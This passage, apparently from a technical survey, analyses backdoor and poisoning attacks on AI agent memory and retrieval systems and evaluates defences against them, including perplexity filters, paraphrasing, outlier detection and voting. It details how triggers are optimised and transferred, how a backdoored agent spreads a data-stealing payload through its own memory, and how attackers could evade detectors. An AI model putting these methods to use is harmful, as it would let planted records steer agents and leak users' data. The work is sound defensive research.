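The payload is an extra function call, added to the correct action, that requests the user's information. The researchers only recorded whether the model produced this call. Both restrictions were necessary. Without the dormant loss, the model produced the payload for 93% of triggered screenshots even when its memory was empty. Without the gate loss, it produced the payload for 97% of clean screenshots when its memory was contaminated.

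The rare exceptions in the dormant loss start the attack. After deployment, the model occasionally produces the payload in response to the square, and the agent saves this output as an ordinary experience. If a later search retrieves it, the model is more likely to produce the payload again, and the agent then stores another copy. No one has to write to the memory from outside, and the model's weights don't change along the way.

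The first copy doesn't always spread. Suppose an agent keeps its last five outputs in memory, and one contaminated output gives a 30% chance of producing the payload at each triggered step. The chance of at least one more copy before the first drops out is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If no new copy appears, the agent returns to the dormant phase until another exception occurs. In the tests, the first payload appeared after 3 to 21 interactions, depending on the agent. AppAgent and SeeAct became active soon afterwards, but Mobile-Agent and Agent-S stayed mostly dormant for several dozen more rounds. All four eventually reached a 100% success rate over a window of ten interactions.

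Zou, Xiang and colleagues report that the attack's overall success rate rose from 0.5% before the memory evolved to more than 95% within 100 interactions. In a simpler simulation, three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters never produced the payload in triggered cases when the memory was empty, but did so in 84% to 100% of them when it had evolved. The result was similar whether the memory returned recent, similar or highly rated entries, so the attack doesn't need similarity search. The two larger models maintained their normal performance on clean tasks, but the smallest model's success rate fell from 14% to between 5% and 7%.

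Several choices made activation easier than it might be in practice. The researchers put the square on every screenshot in the main tests. When they varied the share of marked screenshots from 10% to 100%, the attack was weaker at lower shares. They also inserted memories into the prompt with the same wording as in training, although they assume the attacker doesn't know how the agent is built. And they replayed stored screenshots instead of carrying out the agent's actions, so a wrong step never led to a different page.

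The researchers selected 15% of the training examples for poisoning, but triggered examples made up half of each training batch. An attacker who could only add examples to the dataset would not control the proportion in each batch, although the attacker is supposed to need only a small part of the fine-tuning data.

Deleting contaminated records helped only temporarily. Zou, Xiang and colleagues cleared every payload from Agent-S's memory at round 13, but the backdoored model filled it with payloads again until the attack's success rate reached 100%. Continually adding clean records held the rate to about 50%. Because the backdoor is in the model rather than the store, the operator has to replace the model. Old payloads in memory may still have some effect after that, since payloads planted in the memory of a model without the backdoor succeeded 10% of the time in the same study.

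## Transfer to other embedding models

To optimize a trigger or a passage, an attacker needs an embedder they can run themselves, called a surrogate, and the victim may use a different one. Each embedder learns its own space in training, so two models give the same text unrelated coordinates. The vectors may also differ in length. MiniLM, a small open embedder, represents a text with 384 numbers, while most of the others in these tests use 768. An attack transfers if a trigger or passage optimized on the surrogate also works on the victim's embedder.

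Embedding models can also tokenize text differently. HotFlip picks tokens, but the attacker can plant only text, which the victim's model tokenizes by its own rules. Ben-Tov and Sharif found in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that this retokenization can spoil an attack even when the attacker has the right model. For example, the method of Zhong and colleagues can produce token sequences that become very different tokens when they are converted to text and tokenized again.

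Some attackers don't need transfer, because many systems run on public embedders. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter books into OpenWebUI, an open-source chat application that uses MiniLM by default. They then inserted ten passages from their earlier experiments with MiniLM, each combining a negative claim about Harry with optimized text. For 20 new questions, a planted passage reached the top three 65% of the time, and the answer turned negative 35% of the time. Without the optimized text, the claim reached the top three for 5% of the questions and never changed the tone of an answer. Transfer matters when the operator has trained its own embedder or rents one whose weights are private.

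### Phantom on an unknown retriever

Chaudhari and colleagues tested the Phantom attack on Chat with RTX, an Nvidia program that answers questions from files on the user's own computer. They knew which language model it ran, but Nvidia hadn't disclosed the retriever. They built two passages using Contriever and planted one in each of two stores.

In one test, the trigger was "Xbox" and the store was the small set of gaming texts that comes with the program. The planted passage ranked first, and the model opened its answers with the hostile statement. In the other test, the trigger was "credit" and the store held about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The model repeated the emails it had retrieved, which an attacker could use to extract private data. The program did not retrieve the planted file for a finance question that didn't contain the trigger.

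The evidence covers two triggers and a handful of questions, which the paper shows as screenshots without a success rate. The gaming test was also easy. A small store is likely to have few other passages about Xbox, and the planted command itself named Xbox, so a file with no optimized text might have ranked first too. The email test is more convincing because "credit" was common in the store and didn't appear in the command. But Nvidia's retriever may happen to resemble Contriever, and two successes on one product can't show how often a passage would work on an unfamiliar embedder.

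The paper's appendix suggests that a passage optimized for one embedding model usually doesn't transfer to another. A passage built on Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and never on the Dense Passage Retriever or ANCE. Passages built directly on the fine-tuned version did far better. Changing the store didn't reduce retrieval success. A passage optimized with queries from MS MARCO always reached the top five on Natural Questions.

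Differences in embedding length may explain part of this. Contriever uses the dot product, which favours long embeddings. ANCE also uses the dot product, but its last layer normalizes the embeddings, so an attacker can gain little by making them longer.

### Triggers on five and eight embedders

AgentPoison's trigger should transfer more easily than Phantom's passage, because the planted keys and the victim's query both contain it. If the trigger moves texts strongly in any direction in the new embedding space, keys and queries move together. Phantom's garbled passage instead has to match the effect of an ordinary word in a space that the attacker has never seen.

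Chen and colleagues optimized triggers on five open embedders and tested each trigger on the others and on ada-002, a 2022 OpenAI model available only through a paid API. They report high transfer on all three agents, and better transfer between embedders with similar training. The Dense Passage Retriever, ANCE and BGE all learned by contrasting right and wrong passages, while REALM and ORQA learned together with a language model.

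Chen and colleagues explain the transfer by saying that AgentPoison searches for a region that is unique in meaning. If no ordinary query falls there in one model, probably none does in another model trained on similar data. Triggers transfer better within groups of models, which fits this explanation, but the groups differ in training method, and the explanation is about training data. If the driving agent's transfer test also used the embedders that Chen and colleagues had trained on that agent's data, those models had more in common than a public surrogate and a private embedder would.

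The comparison also needs a baseline trigger that was not optimized for retrieval. The paper's main tests included one, BadChain's trigger of rare words. With that trigger, 1% to 49% of queries retrieved only planted records, depending on the setting. A transferred trigger could do as well just by being unusual, so only a higher rate would show that the optimization carried over.

Wang and colleagues ran a larger test of MemPoison on eight embedders: MiniLM, E5, GTR-T5, all-MPNet, Arctic, Contriever, BGE-Small and ANCE. They optimized a trigger on each embedder and checked whether the planted record ranked first on the others. Transfer was good between many pairs but weaker whenever the target was all-MPNet.

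Benign accuracy hardly depended on which embedder the attacker used. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the isolation loss also transfers, but benign accuracy is only indirect evidence of that, as it was in their earlier test of the loss.

### Crowded spaces and hubs

Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between targets to the shape of the embedding space. In an *anisotropic* space, embeddings lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. *Hubness* means a few vectors are close to a very large number of others. A record planted at such a hub would rank high for many queries.

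Embedding models differ widely in how close together they place unrelated texts. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared search queries with unrelated offensive statements and found an average cosine similarity of 0.685 for E5, but 0.016 for MiniLM and 0.001 for all-MPNet. The cosine similarity between two 768-dimensional vectors with random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.04.

A simple model shows how crowding creates hubs. Suppose every embedding has length one and is the sum of a part shared by all texts and an individual part at right angles to it. If the shared part has length a, two unrelated texts have a cosine of a². A text that points exactly along the shared direction has a cosine of a with every text, which is higher than a² because a is less than one. For E5, a is the square root of 0.685, or about 0.83.

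The text at the centre still has to outrank genuine records. Let s be the cosine between the individual parts of a query and a genuine record. The record's score is

a² + (1 − a²) · s

and the text at the centre outranks it whenever s is below a/(1 + a). The table applies this to the five embedders that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested with cosine similarity:

| Embedder | Cosine of unrelated texts | Score of a text at the centre | Outranks records with s below |
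|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.685 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| all-MPNet | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With E5, one text could outrank every record that is only moderately related to the query, whatever the query is about, while with all-MPNet it could outrank only records that are almost unrelated. Closely relevant records would still rank higher with either model, so the attacker also has to match the subject of the queries.

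### GASLITE and the choice of embedder

Ben-Tov and Sharif built the GASLITE attack to measure how much embedders differ in the worst case. The attacker has white-box access to the embedder but can't read the store. Each planted passage starts with a claim the attacker wants to spread, followed by 100 optimized tokens. The targeted queries only have to share a subject, such as Harry Potter or mortgages, and don't need a special trigger.

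The objective is the same as in corpus poisoning, to bring the passage close to the average embedding of some sample queries. GASLITE searches for the text more effectively in three ways:

- It replaces tokens at many positions after each gradient computation, checking the true score of every candidate.
- It averages the gradient over many slightly altered versions of the text, which makes HotFlip's estimates more reliable.
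- It rejects token sequences that would change when written out as text and tokenized again.

Leaving out any one of these lowered the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

By adding ten passages to a store of 8.8 million, GASLITE put a passage in the top ten results for more than half of unseen queries on the chosen subjects, on average, with six of nine embedders. With the two versions of Contriever, one passage was enough to reach the top ten for all of these queries. When GASLITE targeted queries on every subject at once, 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5% to 20% of queries with most embedders.

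Embedders that use the dot product were generally easier to attack than those that use cosine similarity, and the attack worked best where it could produce embeddings with unusually large norms. Contriever, the usual choice in earlier papers, is therefore a poor guide to other models. Among cosine-similarity embedders, those whose embeddings cluster closely together, such as E5, were easier to attack than MiniLM. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that an attacker needs more passages when queries are spread widely across the embedding space, but they leave the cause to later work.

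### Does crowding help a trigger?

Wang and colleagues found a similar trend for MemPoison. They measured crowding with 5,000 random pairs of texts from a collection of chat histories, and triggers transferred better to the more crowded embedders. They suggest that a trigger can form a tight cluster more easily in a crowded space.

Crowding alone can't produce this effect in the simple model above. Suppose a triggered query's individual part has a cosine of 0.9 with the planted record's and 0.6 with the best clean record's. With no shared part, those are also the final scores. Adding E5's shared part raises them to 0.97 and 0.87, which narrows the gap but still leaves the planted record first. To produce the effect, crowding would have to change what the trigger itself does.

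A hub wouldn't suit a backdoor either, because a record at the centre of the cone scores equally well for triggered and normal queries and would be retrieved without the trigger. MemPoison's isolation loss pushes away from ordinary records. Hubs better explain attacks like GASLITE, which target many ordinary queries.

Two embedders also fit the trend poorly. MiniLM is about as uncrowded as all-MPNet, but Wang and colleagues single out only all-MPNet as a hard target. ANCE is one of the most crowded embedders in their test, yet Phantom's passage never transferred to it from Contriever. Crowding may help a shared trigger work on a new embedder but not help a passage built to fit one embedder's space.

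The trend is only a correlation across eight models, which also differ in training data, size and similarity measure. With eight points, a correlation coefficient has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. GASLITE does not independently confirm the trend, because its nine embedders include seven of these eight and it measured success with white-box access, not transfer. The measure of crowding is also not very stable. Arctic was among the most crowded embedders for Wang and colleagues but only moderately crowded for Ben-Tov and Sharif, who used different texts and perhaps a different version of the model.

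A stronger test would vary only how crowded the embeddings are. Researchers could train the same embedder several times on the same data, changing the strength of a penalty that spreads the embeddings out, and then run the same triggers on each version.

### What happens when texts are joined

Xian and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2024). They examined what happens to an embedding when someone joins two texts. If the embeddings of a question q and a document p are nearly at right angles, they found that

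f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, with v · f(q) ≈ 0

where f is the embedder and q ⊕ p is the joined text. They call this the orthogonal augmentation property and report that it holds for several leading retrievers.

The property explains why a planted text can follow a copy of the question with something unrelated. Since v is at right angles to f(q), adding the unrelated text doesn't change the dot product with the question. Cosine similarity falls because the joined embedding is longer, but not necessarily by much. If f(q) has length one, the cosine is 0.89 when v has length 0.5 and 0.71 when v has length one. None of this depends on a particular model's coordinates, so such a text should work on many embedders without optimization. PoisonedRAG's version for attackers without access to the embedder uses the same trick.

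Xian and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation applies only if the question and document embeddings start out nearly at right angles. This is typical of unrelated texts in MiniLM and all-MPNet, but not in E5, where the average cosine between unrelated texts is 0.685. Models that spread unrelated texts apart therefore have their own weakness, and spreading embeddings out would not stop an attacker who can guess the question.

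The same reasoning can be extended to triggers, with one further assumption that Xian and colleagues don't make: that a trigger adds the *same* vector v to every query. Take two queries of length one with a cosine of 0.2, and let the attacker plant the first one with the trigger. The victim then asks the second one with the trigger. The store also holds a clean record that has a cosine of 0.8 with the victim's original question, and v is at right angles to all three. The scores depend on the length of v:

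| Length of v | Planted record | Clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

The clean record scores well above the planted one with the weaker trigger, but slightly below it with the stronger one. The direction of v doesn't matter as long as it is far from the clean records. A trigger could therefore transfer between two models even if its effect points in completely different directions in each, provided the effect is strong and consistent in both.

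What Wang and colleagues saw in the attention weights of MiniLM's last layer is consistent with this. These weights show how much each token contributes to the processing of the others. When they put the trigger in front of an example question, the trigger's tokens received more attention and the question's key words received less. They examined only one question and one layer, and didn't repeat the test on the other embedders. If all-MPNet gave less attention to the trigger, that would explain its resistance more directly than the shape of its embedding space does.

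### Commercial embedders, keyword search and rerankers

The only commercial embedder these papers name as a target is ada-002. Chen and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test its successors or other current paid models.

Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked three newer open embedders with white-box access. For a single known query, GASLITE's passage always reached the top ten. For queries on a chosen subject, Qwen3-Embedding and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average older model, and Stella, the largest of the three at 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly more resistant. A newer design evidently gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights, but these tests don't show whether a passage or trigger optimized on another model would work on these newer ones.

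Many search systems combine embeddings with keyword search, usually BM25, which scores records higher when they share rare words with the query. None of the three trigger attacks was tested on such a hybrid system. Wang and colleagues expect that transfer may be worse on hybrid systems and leave the question to future work.

For their own trigger, the opposite is quite possible. A common form of BM25 gives a word that occurs in n of N records the weight

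ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Keyword search doesn't depend on an embedder. In a memory of 2,001 records, it gives a weight of 7.2 to an invented name that occurs only in the planted record and 0.7 to a word that occurs in 1,000 records, so a query containing the name would strongly favour the planted record. Phantom's trigger is a common word that many genuine records also contain, so its passage would gain much less.

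A reranker is a model that reads the query together with each retrieved text and reorders the texts. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (November 2026) covers poisoning attacks on systems with a reranker and, as its title indicates, describes the protection as incomplete. The papers on Phantom, AgentPoison and MemPoison don't test rerankers separately. The closest thing to such a test is the selection step in AgentPoison's driving agent, which can't help when every retrieved record is planted.

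## Detecting triggers and planted records

An operator can look for a retrieval backdoor's trigger in incoming queries or for its planted records in the store. Published tests of the same detector can seem to contradict each other because one group applied it to queries and another to records.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter scores a text with a small language model and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. Chen and colleagues applied one to the queries of two of their agents. In a separate test, they had a language model rephrase each query before the search. The table shows end-to-end success rates. The no-defence figures are ranges over the four combinations of language model and embedder in their main experiment.

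| Attack | Agent | No defence | Perplexity filter | Rephrased query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Driving | 37–43% | 4.6% | 13.2% |
| BadChain | Driving | 38–50% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
| AgentPoison | Driving | 55–60% | 47.2% | 50.0% |
| GCG | Question answering | 37–64% | 24.0% | 28.0% |
| BadChain | Question answering | 44–62% | 42.0% | 36.0% |
| AgentPoison | Question answering | 59–73% | 61.2% | 62.0% |

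On the driving agent, the filter stopped GCG, whose trigger contains fragments of code, but AgentPoison lost only about 10 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the small drop to their trigger's readability. BadChain's trigger, a phrase of rare words written by a language model, also passed, so a readable phrase seems to be enough to pass the filter even without AgentPoison's optimization. The question-answering results are weaker evidence about the filter, because any wrong answer there counts as a successful attack.

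Wang and colleagues instead filtered records, discarding any candidate memory whose GPT-2 perplexity was above a threshold. The third column below is for MemPoison's trigger attached to the payload without the connecting sentence, and the last column gives benign accuracy during the MemPoison runs.

| Highest perplexity allowed | AgentPoison | Trigger without bridge | MemPoison | Benign accuracy |
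|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0% | 0% | 40% | 71% |
| 100 | 0% | 19% | 66% | 78% |
| 150 | 17% | 55% | 87% | 85% |
| 200 | 39% | 59% | 88% | 86% |

Wang and colleagues don't name the memory system for this test, but it seems to have been a plain store. The trigger without a bridge succeeded in 59% of cases here under the loosest filter, compared with at most 18% on any selective memory. On a plain store with no filter, AgentPoison succeeded in 43% to 72% of cases and MemPoison in 92% to 99%, so the strictest filter greatly weakened both.

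The filter also removed useful records. A clean plain store gave 87% to 93% accuracy, depending on the agent. In the AgentPoison runs at the strictest threshold, accuracy was only 75% although the attack never succeeded, so the filter must have caused most of the loss.

The two tests are compatible. AgentPoison's coherence loss makes the triggered query look natural, and a few odd words barely change the average in a long driving query. Wang and colleagues tested a record that joins the same kind of trigger to an unrelated payload, and AgentPoison's optimization does nothing to make that combination fluent.

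Attackers can also hide a garbled string in a fluent record. *BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared planted and clean passages by their average token probability under GPT-2 and found them hard to tell apart. The paper's explanation is that the garbled prefix is much shorter than the natural text after it. If ordinary tokens each have a negative log-probability of 3 and garbled ones 9, putting 20 garbled tokens before 200 ordinary ones raises the perplexity only from 20 to 35. A filter that scored every stretch of 20 tokens separately would find a perplexity of about 8,000 at the start. Phantom can't hide its string this way, because its 128 optimized tokens far outnumber those of a one-line command.

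Zhang and colleagues filtered stored texts by perplexity in their benchmark. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison's success rate was 99% without the filter and 100% with it. On SQuAD, the filter lowered the rate from 100% to 64%. In this version of the attack, the planted text was a trigger followed by a readable instruction to refuse, which may have diluted the trigger's effect on the perplexity score.

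*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* describes a filter that checks individual tokens, so fluent text elsewhere in a record doesn't offset an improbable token. The filter uses the embedder's gradients to find the tokens that contribute most to a text's similarity with the query, masks them and has a language model estimate how probable each one was in its position. An invented name like MemPoison's trigger should get a low probability, but so might a genuine surname or the name of a new drug, which makes the threshold hard to set for a personal or medical memory.

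### Paraphrasing: why the results conflict

Rephrasing a query should remove a trigger that depends on exact wording. Chen and colleagues report that AgentPoison still succeeded for 50% of rephrased driving queries and 62% of rephrased questions, but only for 17% of rephrased queries to the health agent. Wang and colleagues report that paraphrasing reduced AgentPoison's success rate to zero.

Chen and colleagues reworded either the trigger alone or the whole query, leaving the planted records unchanged. The table shows how often the search then returned only planted records.

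| Agent | Main experiment | Trigger reworded | Whole query reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 78–84% | 66.0% | 78.4% |
| Question answering | 58–67% | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| Health records | 97–100% | 85.1% | 34.0% |

The difference between the driving and health agents probably comes from how the rewriting model handled the trigger. When the model rewords the trigger alone, it has to produce something with a similar meaning, but when it rewords a whole query, it can drop words that don't seem to belong. The driving trigger reads like an instruction, so the model would be more likely to keep it than the health trigger, which is two unrelated words.

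The question-answering figures can't be used to measure the effect of rewording, because retrieval was better with a damaged trigger than with the intact one in the main experiment. The runs must have differed in some other way, such as in the trigger used or the number of planted records.

On the driving agent, small spelling changes weakened the trigger more than rewording did. Inserting three random letters into the trigger reduced retrieval to 46.9%, while inserting a whole word left it at 78.4%. Chen and colleagues explain that a few letters can change more than three tokens, which can completely alter the trigger's meaning.

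Wang and colleagues tested four paraphrasing models, each applied to candidate records before storage and to queries before the search. AgentPoison never succeeded, but MemPoison succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases.

If a model drops the trigger while rewriting a query, the attacker can try again, but if it drops the trigger from the only planted record, every later query fails. Rewriting both the query and the record also makes it less likely that both copies of the trigger survive. If each copy independently survived 60% of the time, both would survive 36% of the time.

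That calculation doesn't explain a success rate of zero, so the form of the record must matter too. A paraphraser, like a selective memory, can drop a trigger unrelated to the payload. MemPoison's own trigger did equally badly without its connecting sentence, at 0% to 4%. AgentPoison faced different defences in the two papers, so an operator who rewrites only queries shouldn't expect the protection that Wang and colleagues found.

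Rewriting everything also lowers benign accuracy. In the AgentPoison runs, where the attack never succeeded, it was 76% to 84%, roughly ten points below that of a clean plain store.

In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, paraphrasing lowered AgentPoison's success rate from 99% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 100% to 19% on SQuAD. These lower figures probably overstate how well the attack still worked, because Phantom, which had retrieved nothing and never succeeded on either dataset before paraphrasing, appeared to succeed on 30% and 17% of questions afterward.

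This probably happened because Zhang and colleagues kept only questions that the model didn't already refuse to answer. Rewording undoes that selection, so the model refuses some of the new versions even without an attack. If AgentPoison's results include as many of these refusals as Phantom's, the attack itself accounts for about 18 points on Natural Questions and 2 on SQuAD.

Rewording a question is less effective against an attack that relies on its meaning. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* describes planted texts made of a medical question followed by unrelated information. After GPT-4 rephrased the users' questions, the planted text still reached the top two results about 80% of the time in most settings.

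### Masking parts of the query

Xue and colleagues propose testing a query for a trigger by replacing one token with a mask, embedding the query again and measuring how far its similarity to the retrieved passage falls. Masking a word in an ordinary query makes little difference because many words contribute to the match, but masking a trigger causes a sharp fall because the match depends on it.

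This works for a trigger of one token. With two tokens, either may be enough to keep the similarity high, so the operator has to mask both at once. An invented example shows what happens when the length is unknown. Suppose that every query starts with a similarity of 0.80 to its top passage, and the operator records the largest fall that any mask of a given length produces:

| Adjacent tokens masked | Clean query | One-token trigger | Two-token trigger |
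|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

With one-token masks, a threshold of 0.30 catches the one-token trigger but misses the two-token trigger, which scores even lower than the clean query. Two-token masks catch both triggers at the same threshold. Three-token masks remove so much of a short question that clean queries also exceed 0.30, and raising the threshold to 0.46 leaves a margin of only a few hundredths.

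In Xue and colleagues' plots, masking two tokens separated queries with two-token triggers from clean ones much better than masking one did, and longer masks made the two groups overlap. They report distributions of similarity gaps rather than detection and false-alarm rates, so it isn't clear how many ordinary users such a test would inconvenience.

The operator could test blocks of several lengths. A query of 20 tokens has 105 blocks of one to six adjacent tokens, so the test needs 105 extra embeddings, which many systems can handle. But each length needs its own threshold, and running more tests produces more false alarms. If each of the six tests wrongly flagged 2% of clean queries, together they could flag up to 12%.

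Questions about one person or company are harder to handle because hiding the name "Netflix" in a question about Netflix would also sharply reduce the question's similarity to a genuine passage about the company. In the question-answering tests, Xue and colleagues inserted keywords into questions on other subjects, where a single word is less likely to dominate the similarity score. The false-alarm rate on real questions about named subjects could therefore be higher than their plots suggest.

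An attacker who expects this test could optimize the trigger to still match after any one or two tokens are removed. AgentPoison's triggers for driving and question answering already have five or six tokens. Building in this redundancy would probably reduce retrieval success somewhat, because each token would have to contribute more to the match by itself.

### Embedding length

A detector can also examine a record's embedding instead of its words. Zhong and colleagues suggested checking the embedding's length, or norm. A passage meant to be retrieved for every query can't be at a small angle to all of them, so it needs a large norm to get a high dot product. Xue and colleagues argue that a triggered passage doesn't need a large norm, because the queries it targets already have similar embeddings. Their plots show little difference in norm between planted and clean passages.

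Zhang and colleagues' test seems to support this. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison scored 100% and BadRAG 36% with a norm filter, compared with 99% and 35% without it. But the test ranked texts by cosine similarity, which ignores embedding length, so a long embedding would not have helped an attacker. Phantom did far better with the dot product, which suggests that its passages rely on long embeddings and that a norm filter is more likely to work in that setting.

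Xian and colleagues found that a norm filter worked against their own attack when the embedder was Contriever, but not in general. They suggest that Contriever gives longer texts embeddings with larger norms. If so, the filter was partly detecting long texts, and an attacker could avoid it by writing shorter ones. A norm filter also can't distinguish between texts if the embedder scales every embedding to a norm of one.

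### Outliers

Xian and colleagues propose a detector that also accounts for direction. The operator collects clean documents related to the queries that need protection, called the anchor set, and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix S of their embeddings. The covariance matrix describes how widely the embeddings spread in each direction. The score of a new document with embedding x is its squared Mahalanobis distance:

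s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S)/d) I

Here d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix, Tr(S) is the sum of the variances, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the operator chooses by cross-validation.

Suppose clean embeddings have two entries, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. A document at (3, 0) is farther from the centre than one at (0, 2) but less unusual. With β = 0, the first document scores 1 and the second scores 16.

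The β term is needed because embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. If the anchor set is small, some directions show almost no variation by chance, and dividing by those tiny variances makes the scores unstable. With β = 0.1, the two scores become 1.05 and 5.8, so the second document still stands out, but less than before.

The detector works on Xian and colleagues' attack because clean documents are far from the questions that retrieve them. With Contriever, the average angle between a medical question and its five nearest textbook passages was about 70 degrees. A planted text that begins with a copy of the question stays close to that question, and therefore away from the clean documents.

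The tests covered three medical collections of about 126,000 to 2 million documents and three embedders, and the reported detection was near-perfect in almost all cases. The detector also caught more than 95% of PoisonedRAG's texts, which likewise contain the targeted question. These attacks target questions that the attacker has guessed, so the tests don't measure how well the detector works against an optimized trigger.

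Xian and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchor documents' scores, so 5% of the anchor documents exceed it. The false-alarm rate on new clean documents is probably somewhat higher, because the operator estimated the mean and covariance from those same anchor documents.

At a 5% false-positive rate, a scan of 2 million clean documents would flag 100,000. If the store also held ten planted texts and the detector caught them all, about one flagged document in 10,000 would be planted. Checking only retrieved texts is more practical, but a query that fetches five clean documents would still have a 23% chance of losing at least one, if the errors were independent.

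The method also fits stores less well when their clean entries resemble queries. A page of frequently asked questions would resemble the planted texts because it contains questions too. In agent memory, the search compares new queries with old ones, so every clean key looks like a query, and the contrast that exposes Xian and colleagues' planted texts would largely disappear.

AgentPoison's records should stand out for a different reason, since the uniqueness loss rewards distance from clean records. The required distance depends on how tightly the trigger clusters queries. If the cluster has radius r, the earlier guarantee requires clean records to be more than 3r from its centre.

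For embeddings of length one, a loose cluster with r = 0.4 needs a distance of 1.2, or a cosine of 0.28. A record that far from all others in its store is easy to notice in a crowded embedding space. With r = 0.1, a distance of 0.3 is enough, or a cosine of 0.96, so the planted record could have clean neighbours almost as close as a paraphrase would be.

An attacker who knows about the detector would therefore try to make the cluster tighter and stop pushing it away once it is far enough. With MemPoison, the attacker could limit the distance by lowering the margin in the isolation loss. Many embedders may have no trigger that groups very different queries within a distance of 0.1, so outlier detection could at least restrict the attacker's choices.

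### Clusters and single records

Several planted records with the same trigger lie close together, so an operator could look for unusually dense groups. Cheng and colleagues suggest this defence against TrojanRAG, which plants thousands of records. AgentPoison needs far fewer. Genuine stores also contain dense groups, such as successive versions of a document or an agent's records of a routine task.

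MemPoison usually plants only one record, which can't form a cluster. In a plot of embeddings by Wang and colleagues, clean and triggered texts separate clearly, but they made that plot by adding the trigger to 2,000 texts. An operator inspecting the store would see only one of those points. An attacker would gain little by planting more records. In a memory of 8,000 clean records, one planted record ranked first for most triggered queries, and two were enough for all of them.

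The operator might instead look for hubs, which are records retrieved for unusually many queries, by counting how often each record appears in the results for a set of ordinary queries. With 1,000 queries, five results each and 2,000 records, the average record appears 2.5 times. A corpus-poisoning passage that reaches the top results for 84% of queries would appear about 840 times.

A well-isolated backdoor record would never appear in the retrieval results, but that would not make it suspicious. Even if retrieval were random, about 8% of the records (160 in this example) would never appear, and real retrieval is less even. Counting retrievals therefore detects attacks that affect all queries but misses those that activate only on a trigger.

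The cluster does become visible in the query log once someone uses the trigger repeatedly, because queries on different subjects lie close together and retrieve the same record. An operator could also search for the trigger in advance, because AgentPoison and MemPoison both place it in the stored text that the retriever compares with queries. The operator would add short phrases from each record to unrelated questions and check whether that record always comes first.

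With 2,000 records, 20 phrases per record and 10 questions, this takes 400,000 embeddings. A genuine record about someone with a rare name might also often rank first, so the operator would still have to review the results by hand. The approach wouldn't reliably find Phantom's passages, whose optimized strings don't have to contain the trigger word.

TrustRAG looks for clusters only among the texts that a query has retrieved, then has the language model assess the remaining texts against its own knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it lowered AgentPoison's success rate from 99% to 2% on Natural Questions and from 100% to 4% on SQuAD. The attack had filled all five retrieval slots with similar planted texts, which is an ideal case for clustering. If a system retrieves only one record, there is nothing to cluster, so only the language model's assessment could help.

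The Phantom runs suggest how much TrustRAG reduces accuracy, because that attack failed even without a defence. The undefended model answered 99% of those questions correctly on both datasets. With TrustRAG, it answered 82% correctly on Natural Questions and 58% on SQuAD. All of these questions contained a trigger word, so the loss on ordinary questions may differ, but a drop this large would matter to most operators.

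### Tracing a bad answer back

Detection can also begin after an attack has succeeded. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, another 2025 paper by several members of Zhang and colleagues' group, aims to trace a reported wrong answer back to the stored texts responsible for it. The operator has to examine only the few texts that the query retrieved instead of the whole store.

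A simple way to find which record caused an answer is to remove one retrieved record at a time and see whether the answer changes. This works when one planted record is responsible. If all the retrieved records are planted, as in a successful AgentPoison attack by the strict definition, removing one may change nothing because the others still lead to the same action.

The operator would then have to remove the whole retrieved set and search again, which may return more planted records. With 20 planted records and k = 3, removing them all takes seven rounds. Judging the texts by their content is quicker but can miss AgentPoison's truthful driving examples.

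A retrieval backdoor makes errors hard to reproduce. A user who reports a wrong answer may paraphrase the question and leave out the trigger, and the system will then behave normally. The operator needs to log the exact text of each query, including anything the agent added from a web page or document, and the identifiers of the records it retrieved.

Once the operator has found a planted record, they can use the same log to see which other queries retrieved it. Comparing those queries can reveal the trigger, and searching the store for that phrase may uncover planted records that no one has reported. However, this depends on someone noticing the first bad answer. People will probably notice a car that stops for no reason, but they may miss a slightly slanted news summary.

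## Limiting what a retrieved record can do

Every detector misses some planted records, so an operator may also want to limit the harm those records can do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence that answers the question from each retrieved record separately and then combines the answers.

### A vote among separate answers

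An ordinary RAG system puts all k retrieved records into one prompt, so an instruction in one of them can override the rest. RobustRAG runs the language model once per record, with only that record and the question in the prompt, and lets it reply "I don't know". For multiple-choice questions, the answer with the most votes wins, and a planted record controls only its own vote, whatever it contains.

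Suppose k = 5, the right answer is A and the attacker wants B. Each planted record that enters the top five pushes out the lowest-ranked clean one. The table shows how the votes for A and B depend on the number of clean records that contain the answer. Clean records that don't contain it lead to "I don't know", which doesn't count as a vote.

| Planted records retrieved | All clean records help | Only the top two help | Only the top one helps |
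|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4–1 | 2–1 | 1–1 |
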